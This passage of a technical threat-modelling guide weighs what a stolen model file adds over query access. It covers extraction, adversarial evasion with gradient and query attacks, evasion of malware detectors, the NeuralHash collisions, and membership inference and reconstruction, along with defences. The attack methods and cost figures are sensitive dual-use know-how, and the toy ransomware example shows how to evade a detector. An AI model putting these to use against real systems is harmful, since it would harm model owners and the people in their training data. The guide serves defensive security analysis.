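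The service doesn't return intermediate activations, which are the values that neurons produce between the input and the final answer. These values can reveal things about the input that the classifier wasn't designed to report. Further training lets a thief adapt a stolen classifier to a related task with less data than a new model would need. It can also remove safeguards from generative models, which produce text or images.

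If someone had added the hidden rule to the small classifier, making it return "yes" whenever c is exactly 0.777, the four queries would still recover the weights, but the attacker's copy would lack the rule. Jagielski and colleagues prove a more general result for small networks that respond only to a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Finding that fraction can take on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 brightness levels and k = 5, that is about 1.1 trillion queries. A copied file contains such behaviour even if the thief never notices it.

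An attacker who queries the service reaches the current version of the model and also captures the effects of the steps that the service adds outside it. A thief with only the file has to guess those steps.

### Whether extraction makes secrecy pointless

Keeping the file secret does little to protect a logistic regression that returns probabilities, because an outsider can get the same parameters through queries for a few cents. The owner should therefore assume that outsiders already have them. Secrecy would make sense only if the service also stopped returning probabilities or limited each customer to very few queries. The file would still need protection against alteration, which an attacker cannot do through queries.

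The argument is much weaker for a deep network. Exact methods have worked only on small networks or single layers, and label-only attacks can need billions of queries. Training a substitute takes less effort but introduces errors, which an attacker may be able to tolerate. Tramèr and colleagues mention work by Papernot and others in which copies that agreed with the original only about 80 per cent of the time could still be used to prepare adversarial examples that often fooled it. Keeping the file secret therefore protects the investment in a deep model better than it prevents evasion, though evasion is easier still with the real file.

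Extraction also leaves more evidence than downloading the file does. An attacker who sends 100,000 queries leaves the owner 100,000 log entries and some time to react. This helps only if someone examines the logs and can connect the same attacker's accounts. The logs are of little use if four queries are enough to expose the model.

To find out whether a stolen file would give an attacker much more than queries do, the model's owner can ask a tester to build the best copy possible with the number of queries allowed to an ordinary customer, or to several customers working together. The owner then compares the copy with the original on normal and unusual inputs. If the two agree almost everywhere, a stolen file would add little, and the threat-model entry for queries deserves the higher priority. If they often disagree, the file gives an attacker something that queries do not, and its theft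 needs a separate entry with its own estimate of harm.

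## How much easier evasion becomes with the file

With the model file, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an input will mislead the classifier. Without it, the attacker must estimate those changes by querying the service or compute them on another model. Researchers have made both methods much more efficient, so how much the file helps now depends heavily on what the service returns and how the owner trained the model.

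### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be an input with the correct label y, and let θ be the parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original. For images, a common choice is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. The two are the same for a yes/no classifier.

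At the input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the small classifier's score is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.77 and the label "yes". The weights are 3, −2 and 1, so lowering a and c and raising b reduces the score the most. Changing each input by e in these directions lowers the score by 3e + 2e + e = 6e, and the label becomes "no" once e reaches 0.2. An attacker who picked the three directions at random would have a one in eight chance of choosing this combination.

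The advantage of knowing the weights over guessing grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of d inputs, and all the weights have the same size w. Changing every input by e moves the score by d × w × e if all the directions are right, but typically by only about √d × w × e if they are random. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, the square root of which is about 388, so a change that follows the weights moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but this is a large part of why a change too faint to notice can fool a classifier that is still accurate on images with visible noise.

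### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for someone with the file is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update in this form:

new x = clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

The attack has five steps:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within ε of it.
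2. Compute the gradient of the loss. A neural network needs only one backward pass, a calculation that runs from the loss back to the inputs and gives every entry of the gradient at once.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each input by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip the result, which means pulling back any input that is now more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

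The table shows PGD on the small classifier with ε = 0.21 and α = 0.08, starting from the original input.

| Step | Input (a, b, c) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 | yes |
| 1 | (0.92, 0.58, 0.12) | 0.72 | yes |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.66, 0.04) | 0.24 | yes |
| 3, after clipping | (0.79, 0.71, −0.01) | −0.06 | no |

Without clipping, the third step would have moved each input 0.24 from its starting value. Taking one large step, which is called the fast gradient sign method, would have worked just as well here because the gradient of this classifier's score is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so several small steps usually work better.

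PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor answer. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely, without outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better, but they did not prove it.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

With score queries, an attacker can measure the gradient by changing one input number at a time, as in the four-query extraction of the small classifier. Doing this for the colour image would take 150,529 queries. PGD uses a new gradient at every step, so ten steps would take about 1.5 million queries. With the file, the same ten steps take ten backward passes and no queries to the service.

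This comparison overstates the file's value, because an attacker without it doesn't have to estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) change all the numbers at once. They add a random pattern to the image and query the model, then subtract the same pattern from the original image and query again. If the target label's probability is higher with the pattern added, the pattern points partly in a useful direction. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by the difference in probability between its two queries, gives a rough gradient that is good enough for PGD.

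The attack targeted Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and had to make it output a randomly chosen wrong category. It succeeded for 99.2 per cent of the images. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, less than a tenth of the number needed to estimate a single gradient naively for the 224 × 224 image.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient. The method starts by covering the image with faint vertical stripes. It then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square within the limit ε, keeping the change only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Squares work well because image networks process small patches of neighbouring pixels, so a solid block of pixels affects the first layer more than the same number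 of scattered pixels.

Square Attack made the ImageNet network ResNet-50 misclassify every test image it had previously classified correctly, with a median of 11 queries and a mean of 73. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the striped pattern that the attack tries first was usually enough.

### Working from labels alone

An attacker learns far less from a service that returns only labels. Ilyas and colleagues estimated the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the target label appeared, since an image further inside the target category keeps its label more often. Each estimate takes many queries, and their attack needed a median of 2.7 million.

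*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a way to carry out untargeted attacks with fewer queries. The attacker starts with a badly distorted version of the image that the classifier already gets wrong, then repeatedly halves the distance between it and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary where the label changes. The attacker then sends slightly altered copies of that point and notes which side each falls on, which reveals the direction the boundary faces. A step in that direction, followed by another search towards the original, gives a less distorted image that still has the wrong label. The process repeats until the distortion is small enough.

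With HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50, the median distance between the altered and original images fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. An older method, Boundary Attack, was still at 31.95 after 5,000 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, its method matched attacks with full access to an ImageNet model. That comparison favours the method because it sets untargeted query attacks against targeted attacks that used the model's gradients. The targeted version did not catch up within 25,000 queries.

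### What the file saves in queries

All the attacks in this table used ImageNet photographs and could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Model | What the service returns | Required result | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Scores | Any error | 100% | 11 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3 | Scores | Any error | 99.7% | 24 |
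| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception v3 | Scores | A chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception v3 | The top label and its score | A chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception v3 | The top label only | A chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker with the file would submit only the finished image, so the query count in every row would fall to one. The reduction is slight in the first two rows and very large in the last. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image-checking service charges at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only.

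*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also reports that powerful attacks that use scores can succeed with dozens of queries, while attacks that use only labels need thousands. Withholding scores is therefore a valuable control while the file stays secret.

Suppose the invented social media platform described earlier also used an image classifier, and a group controlled accounts that could post 1,000 images a day. If the platform leaked the classifier's scores, the group could finish an average attack, which takes 73 queries, within a day. If the group saw only labels, an attack of 10,000 queries would take ten days. If it had the file, it would need to post only the finished image. These attacks were measured on ordinary photographs and undefended networks, so an owner should measure them on the actual classifier before relying on these numbers.

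### Transfer from another model

An attacker can run PGD on a substitute model instead of querying the service, then submit the result. The substitute may be a public model, one the attacker trained on similar data, or a copy built by extraction. This transfer often works because the decision boundaries of two models trained for the same task tend to be close together, so an input pushed well past one may also cross the other. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compares query-based and transfer attacks, points out that query limits do not restrict transfer. But transfer is unreliable, and Ilyas and colleagues note that it fails more often when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

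Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when it is built on a good substitute instead of the model itself. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, and a network trained on adversarial examples. Each attack below used seven steps of PGD and the same limit of 8/255.

| Model on which the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy of the attacked network |
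|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The attacked network itself | 50.0% |
| A separate copy, trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| A separate copy, trained only on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points when it used the file, by 23 when it used the separately trained twin, and by about one when it used a substitute trained on ordinary pictures, even though that substitute had the same architecture. The twin's result also gives a first idea of how much an attack may still achieve after the owner replaces a leaked classifier. These 2017 results come from a single network, but their order is expected, because a substitute helps only to the extent that its gradients resemble those of the model under attack.

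Husky AI is one example of the same pattern. Rehberger reports on his blog, Embrace The Red, that the pictures that fooled public networks did not fool his classifier. Those networks were trained to distinguish many kinds of object, and a substitute trained on husky pictures might have worked better.

With the file, Rehberger needed one step of the fast gradient sign method to make Husky AI classify a picture of a plush rabbit as a husky. According to Embrace The Red, changing each colour value by at most 0.04 raised the picture's husky score from 0.002 to 0.66, though the white background became visibly less white. Rehberger had considered requiring a score of at least 0.6 as one remedy, but the altered rabbit would have passed that test too.

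He later used HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs no gradients, to make the rabbit pass as a husky. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* says he ran the attack on a local copy of the model and left the web service for a later post. The resulting picture was strongly distorted. The experiment shows that the model can be fooled without gradients, but not whether the service would have allowed the necessary queries.

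### Malware detectors and other security classifiers

A malicious program may stop working when it is altered, whereas a photograph remains a photograph. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, consider this the main difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on malware detectors. Changing one byte can make a program crash. Replacing an instruction that writes to a file with one that reads from it can leave the program running but no longer doing what its author wanted.

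A program's instructions also can't be changed by small amounts, as a pixel's colour can. No instruction is slightly different from "write to this file", for example, so the gradient may point to a change that nobody can make. The attacker has to start with changes that leave the program working, such as adding text at the end of its file, and use the model to choose among them. Rosenberg and colleagues note that adding text is much easier than adding instructions.

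The small classifier can serve as a toy malware detector. Let a be 1 if the program encrypts files, let b count the harmless text strings in the program, and let c be 1 if it contacts an unknown server. A program with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 scores 3, so the detector blocks it. Encryption has the largest weight, but ransomware has to encrypt files. An attacker who has read the file sees that each harmless string lowers the score by 2, adds two of them, and gets a score of −1. With only queries, the attacker would have to try many harmless additions to find which ones matter, while submitting malicious programs to a security company.

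Evasion is harder without the file, but still possible. Eykholt and colleagues describe a test by the security company Kaspersky on its own malware detector. In the scenario, a customer's computer summarises each suspicious program as a list of features and uploads only the list. The service accepted every query and returned only a yes or no. The researchers collected harmless and malicious programs, used the service's answers to label them, trained a substitute model, and used it to prepare programs that evaded the real detector.

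The toy detector also suggests a defence that works even after a theft. If the owner trains it so that nothing an attacker can freely add has a negative weight, adding harmless text cannot lower the score. The detector will be somewhat less accurate on legitimate programs, because it can no longer treat such text as evidence that a program is harmless.

### NeuralHash on the phone

The best-known attack on a model that customers already held was on Apple's NeuralHash. NeuralHash is a hashing model rather than a classifier, and it turns a picture into a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that phones would use these codes to compare photographs with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud.

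A version of the model was already in the phones' software. Within weeks, developers had extracted it, and others had used it to produce pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. An attacker who has the parameters can do this with the same kind of optimisation as PGD, but minimising the difference between two codes instead of maximising a loss. An attacker could use the method to alter a banned picture until its code no longer matches, or to alter a harmless picture until its code does match, so that its owner comes under suspicion.

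Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. Its design also included a second, independent hash that ran only on Apple's servers, so a picture built to match the first hash would probably fail the second check. This protects against false accusations but not against evasion, because a banned picture whose hash no longer matches on the phone never reaches the second check. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, so nobody tested the complete system in use.

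### Defences that lapse when the file leaks

Rate limits, hidden scores and query detectors lose nearly all their value once the attacker can run trials in private, as in the content-moderation example. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger advises assuming that a motivated adversary has access to the model.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a detector that examines the history of queries, as Blacklight does, and tests it against attackers who know about it. These attackers disguise their queries, for example by changing the brightness of each image, and can make up to 5 million of them. Such experiments help judge how long a detector can hold off an attacker who doesn't have the file.

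Some recent defences alter the service's answers to mislead attacks that use scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) openly assumes an attacker who can see the scores but cannot access the parameters or gradients, which is a legitimate assumption for an online service. An owner who adopts such a defence should record that assumption in the threat model, because the defence cannot be counted as protection against an attacker who has stolen the file.

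Hidden preprocessing is less clear-cut. The service may clean, compress or randomly resize each image before the model receives it, and the model file may not contain that code. In Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker knows the preprocessing, and it then offers little protection. The attacker runs the real preprocessing on the way forward, but on the backward pass pretends that it leaves the image unchanged. In symbols, if the service computes f(g(x)) and g(x) is close to x, then

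gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

Suppose the service rounds each input of the small classifier to the nearest tenth. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The attacker ignores the rounding and uses the weights as before. Moving each input by 0.26 gives (0.74, 0.76, −0.06), which rounds to (0.7, 0.8, −0.1) and scores −0.6. If the preprocessing is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

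The attacker needs to know what the preprocessing is. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation of it in both the forward and backward passes, so that the attack never ran the real defence, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Preprocessing can therefore still help if a thief has copied only the parameters from a backup. It stops helping if the thief can also read the service's code, so the owner should check whether one account gives access to both the backup and the code.

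### Obscured gradients

Some defences fail even though their inventors tested them against attackers with the file. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors all claimed that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, making the gradient missing, random or numerically useless without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then failed to find those examples, so the defences looked strong. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and overcame six completely and one partly, reducing the accuracy of several to 0 per cent.

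Some test results should warn an owner that the attacks used in the test are flawed. Query attacks should not beat attacks that use the gradient, since someone with the file can do everything that a querying attacker can. A single large step should not beat many small ones. An attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, so any failure is the fault of the attack.

Square Attack gives an example of the first sign. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a handwritten-digit network that had been trained to resist one type of change and attacked it with another. PGD with 100 restarts left its accuracy at 59.8 per cent, while Square Attack, using only the network's scores, reduced it to 16.7 per cent. A tester who had the file and tried only PGD would have greatly overestimated the network's resistance. Tests that assume a stolen file should therefore include query attacks,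 run locally with no limit on the number of queries.

### What adversarial training keeps

Adversarial training puts the defence into the parameters themselves. At each stage of training, the developer runs PGD on the current model and trains it to label the altered examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a problem inside a problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause.

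Adversarial training repeatedly finds input changes that make the model fail, as an attacker would, and adjusts the model to resist them. Because this training already assumes an attacker who can compute gradients, stealing the file does not defeat its purpose. In the study by Athalye and colleagues, it was one of the two defences that did not depend on obscured gradients, and it kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

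Eykholt and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small network, with and without adversarial examples. The table gives both versions' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| Square Attack, using scores | 42.67% | 81.32% |
| PGD, using the file | 2.25% | 51.59% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten points, a loss that applies whether or not anyone attacks. Against an attacker with the file, the adversarially trained network still got about half its answers right, while the ordinary network got almost none right. The last column also suggests that adversarial training makes secrecy more valuable, since the attacker gained about one point without the file and 31 with it.

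The size of that gap is uncertain. In a separate simulation in the same paper, Square Attack fooled the adversarially trained network in all 100 trials, after an average of 72 queries. That result is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 81 per cent, so the attack probably ran for different lengths of time in the two tests.

Larger networks and more training data have since raised the figures. By 2024 the leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, kept a little over 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of the same size. That is a large improvement on 2017, but an attacker with the file can still cause errors on more than a quarter of very simple pictures. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues warn that a network trained against small changes to every pixel has only limited resistance to changes measured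 in another way. Cropping a picture or misspelling a word falls outside the limit entirely.

### What a certificate keeps

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof. A certificate states that no change within a given limit can alter the label of a particular input, whatever method the attacker uses. The small classifier's certificate is easy to calculate. Changing each input by at most e moves the score by at most 6e, so the label cannot change as long as

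e < |s| / 6.

The input (1, 0.5, 0.2) has a score of 1.2, so its guaranteed limit is 0.2. The first input in the earlier adversarial example, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), had a score of −0.1, so its limit is about 0.017. This is why a change of 0.02 was enough to flip the score's sign.

A thief can do the same calculation to find the inputs for which the model's output is closest to changing, but cannot weaken the guarantee. For a related reason, Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study, which covered defences supported only by experiments.

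Proofs are harder for deep networks. One approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, the owner can calculate a statistical limit below which no change to the input would alter the result, with a stated and very low chance of error. The method needs many runs of the model per query and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The guaranteed limit is often smaller than the changes an attacker would be willing to make, and inputs with a narrow majority get no guarantee.

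The threat model can rely fully on a certificate after a theft, but only for the inputs and type of change it covers. If a hypothetical classifier has certificates for 40 per cent of its inputs, its owner should assume that an attacker with the file may succeed on the other 60 per cent until tests show otherwise.

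## What the file reveals about the training data

A thief can also use a copied model file to learn about the people whose records the owner trained it on. Most files don't contain the records themselves, but training adjusts the parameters to fit the records, which leaves traces of them. Most simply, the thief can try to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a classifier only on its HIV patients, confirming that a person's record was used is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

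### The membership game

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Salem and colleagues describe it as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the model's owner:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means drawing a new one from the population.
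3. The challenger trains the model on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the model and the chosen record, and guesses how the coin fell.

A blind guess is right half the time, so researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1. An attacker who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

Because the challenger picks the record at random, this version measures the risk to an average person. The risk can be much higher for someone with an unusual record, which the model may label correctly only if it saw that record in training. To measure the worst case, the owner can let the attacker choose the record instead.

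The most basic attack uses the loss. For the small classifier, the loss on a record is −ln(probability given to the correct label), so a "yes" record with a probability of 0.77 has a loss of about 0.26. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. The attack works best on an overfitted model, one that does much better on its training records than on new ones.

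### From error rates to confidence

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold changes both, so researchers fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate at that setting. They choose a low value, such as 1 or 0.1 per cent, because an attack that is barely better than guessing on average can still identify a few people almost with certainty.

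Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 10 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so a flagged record is a member with a probability of 100/110, or about 91 per cent. Now suppose the 1,000 members are hidden among a million candidates. The attack still flags 100 members, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members, and the probability falls to about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the share of candidates who are members,

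confidence = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) applied this formula to 61 combinations of attack and dataset from well-known papers. It assumed that 10 per cent of candidates were members and required at least 95 per cent confidence. Only 16 combinations passed, and none of the attacks also met the paper's other conditions: a model that was not overfitted, accuracy close to the best available, and a reasonable amount of computation. The paper concludes that membership inference is a weak threat in realistic conditions.

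The review covers only attacks through queries, so it doesn't show what a thief with the file can do. Its condition on computation also understates the risk to small models. It classes any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but training 128 small networks for such an attack took about three hours in one of the experiments described below.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership can reveal a hidden attribute with certainty only if the training set covers a whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in it. This is a good argument about attributes such as income. It is much weaker for the HIV clinic, where being in the training set is itself the secret, as they acknowledge. Membership reveals that secret even if the clinic treated only some of the country's patients.

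### Whether the parameters add anything to the outputs

An attacker with the file can compute the gradient of the loss on a record with respect to each parameter, which shows how training would change the model to fit that record better. Training pushes these gradients towards zero for the records it uses. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) trained an attack model to use this difference to tell training records from others. Using the gradients made the attack 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than using the outputs alone. Using the values inside the network without the gradients added almost nothing. Their attacker already knew half of the training set, which is probably more than someone who stole the file would know.

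Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, gave a reason to expect no improvement at all. They assumed that training ends at a particular set of parameters θ with a probability proportional to

e^(−total loss of θ on the training set / T),

where T describes how random the training is. Adding a record to the training set multiplies this by e^(−loss on that record / T) and a constant that does not depend on θ. To decide whether the record was there, the attacker therefore needs only one number from the model, its loss on that record. The best score is

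(typical loss on models that never saw the record − loss on this model) / T.

The comparison with a typical loss matters because some records are easy to predict, even for models that weren't trained on them. A loss of 0.10 is weak evidence that a record was in the training data if models trained without it have a loss of 0.12, but a loss of 0.40 is strong evidence if their loss is usually 2.0.

Even if the assumption held, the file would help an attacker whose only alternative was a service that returns labels, because a label doesn't reveal the loss. The file would add nothing only if the service returned accurate scores.

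The assumption fails for the usual way of training, according to *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024). It holds for an idealised procedure whose steps shrink towards zero, with carefully chosen noise added. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of fairly large steps, each based on a small batch of records. Suri and colleagues derived the distribution of the final parameters under this method. They found that it also depends on the gradients and on the curvature (how quickly the gradients change) of the loss, and computing either requires the file.

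Suri and colleagues built an attack on this result and compared it with LiRA, a leading attack from 2022 that needs only the model's outputs. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record being tested and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. The new attack did much better on shopping records but slightly worse on one set of handwritten digits. It requires all the training records except the one being tested, and they report that it gets much worse without them. They offer it as a tool for auditors, who may have that data.

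Size is another obstacle, because the curvature calculation uses a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 25 million parameters, the table holds 625 trillion numbers, or 2,500 terabytes at four bytes each. An approximation avoids storing the table, but it took 85 seconds per record even on a very small network.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, found a method that works on larger networks. They use a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, training ends with parameters that are a weighted sum of contributions from individual training records. The small classifier can illustrate this. Leave out the constant and suppose there are three candidate records, whose contributions are (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The only way to add them up to the weights is

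(3, −2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, 0),

so the attacker guesses that the first two records were in the training set. The zero for the third is weaker evidence, because the theory also gives a coefficient of zero to members far from the decision boundary. This helps explain why the attack finds only a small share of members.

Golbari and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA, which works best when all the candidates come from the same source as the training data and the attacker knows both the training settings and what share of the candidates are members.

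For each experiment, the table compares the best attack on the outputs with the new attack on the file. "TPR at 1%" means the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Source | Model and data | Measure | Outputs | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | DenseNet, 25.6 million parameters, small photographs | Accuracy, half of candidates members | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Nasr and colleagues | ResNet, 1.7 million parameters, same photographs | Accuracy, half of candidates members | 62.2% | 64.3% |
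| Suri and colleagues | About 22,500 parameters, shopping records | TPR at 1% | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Suri and colleagues | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | TPR at 1% | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Golbari and colleagues | ResNet-18, small photographs, all three conditions met | TPR at 0.01% | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Golbari and colleagues | ResNet-18, small photographs, only the training settings unknown | TPR at 0.01% | 5.81% | 3.67% |
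| Golbari and colleagues | ResNet-18, small photographs, none of the three conditions met | TPR at 0.01% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

The first row is uncertain because Nasr and colleagues give 54.5 per cent for the attack on DenseNet's outputs in their introduction but 67.7 per cent in their results.

The last three rows matter most to an owner. When all three conditions were met, LiRA found twice as many members as the attack on the file did, and it still found more when only the training settings were unknown. When none were met, the attack on the file found more than twice as many as LiRA. A model registry often stores the settings beside the model, so a thief who reaches the registry may get both. The thief can also run LiRA on the stolen copy, which gives exact scores and leaves no query log for the owner. However, Golbari and colleagues assume that the attacker has a pool of candidates containing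 all or much of the training set, and few outsiders will have one.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that limiting overfitting during training made LiRA substantially less effective. When at most 10 per cent of candidates were members, the attack's positive guesses were often too uncertain to support a claim about a particular person. Almost no reliable signal remained for models good enough to deploy, such as one that recognises German traffic signs. The study does not rule out the risk entirely, since an uncertain guess can still tell an investigator where to look next.

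The parameters can therefore reveal more than the outputs, but how much more depends on the model and on what else the thief knows. Overfitting probably matters more to the owner than which of these attacks the thief uses.

A thief with two versions of a model can also infer whether a training record belonged to the original data or a later update. Nasr and colleagues trained models on part of a dataset, updated them with the rest, and compared the two versions. Their attack distinguished original records from added ones with an accuracy of 58 to 64 per cent. For a hospital, that could hint at when someone became a patient. Old backups therefore add to the privacy risk even when the newest version has already been stolen.

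### Inversion, attribute inference and reconstruction

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already, while in model inversion the attacker tries to produce one. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method, which works like the gradient attacks used for evasion but starts from random noise and stops once the probability of a chosen label passes a set level. A newer version first trains a generator of realistic images on similar data, then searches only among the images the generator can produce.

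Model inversion produces a typical example of a label, which may not match any training record. What this reveals depends on what the label means. Inverting Husky AI would produce something like a husky, but inverting a face recogniser with one label per employee could reveal an employee's face. Fredrikson and others showed this in 2015 with read access to simple models trained on 400 photographs of 40 people. Skilled crowd workers could use a recovered image to pick the right person from a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. The basic method produces poorer images from deep networks, so later methods add a generator to improve them. Inversion is a realistic concern for deployed face recognisers, but much less so for classifiers whose labels each cover thousands of people.

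Attribute inference has two meanings. In the first, the attacker knows part of a training record and tries to infer the rest. Suppose the attacker knows that a person in the small classifier's training data had a = 1, b = 0.5 and the label "yes", but not whether c was 0 or 1. The loss is 0.31 for c = 0 and 0.13 for c = 1, so the attacker guesses 1. They would make the same guess about anyone with those values, in the training data or not, because the guess comes from a general pattern. A model trained on other people would support it equally well.

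Liu and colleagues use the second meaning, in which the attacker uses the network's internal values for a given picture to predict something the model was not built to report. For example, a network that estimates age may also encode race. They tested this with read access to a ResNet-18 network, which has about 11 million parameters, trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. The attack's accuracy was 0.726 when the attacker had similar photographs and 0.719 when they had some of the actual training data. Having training data gave no advantage, which suggests that the attack reveals more about the person in the picture than about the training set. The attack needs only a small extra classifier, so it should also work on large deployed models. However, someone who has the picture could often train a separate model to predict the same attribute.

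Reconstruction recovers actual training records from the parameters, and would be the most serious of these attacks if it worked on ordinary classifiers. It uses the same weighted sum as ImpMIA, but the attacker has no candidate records and must solve for the records as well as their weights. Haim and others demonstrated it in 2022 on a network of about 4 million parameters, trained on 500 small colour pictures to separate vehicles from animals. With read access to the network, they recovered dozens of the pictures almost pixel for pixel.

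Reconstruction is hard to extend to larger training sets because the unknowns come to outnumber the parameters. Each picture has 3,072 numbers, so 500 pictures have about 1.5 million unknowns, fewer than the network's 4 million parameters. But a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 such pictures has only 11 million parameters to determine about 154 million unknowns. Golbari and colleagues note that all attacks of this kind have been limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks. A deployed image classifier is therefore probably safe from wholesale reconstruction, though this count does not rule out recovering a few unusual records. A company that trained a small model on data from a few hundred patients has much less reason for confidence.

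### What differential privacy still guarantees after a theft

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues state the definition in a form that suits a stolen file. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every record and every choice of the other training records,

ln(probability of θ with the record / probability of θ without it) < ε.

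The definition applies to θ itself, so it covers an attacker who has the file, even one who knows every other training record. No computation on θ can weaken the guarantee, including by methods not yet invented. This matters after a theft because the owner cannot take the file back, and the thief can keep it until attacks improve.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the file can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training set by at most e^ε. The table gives the highest confidence the attacker could reach.

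| ε | If half of candidates are members | If one in 1,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

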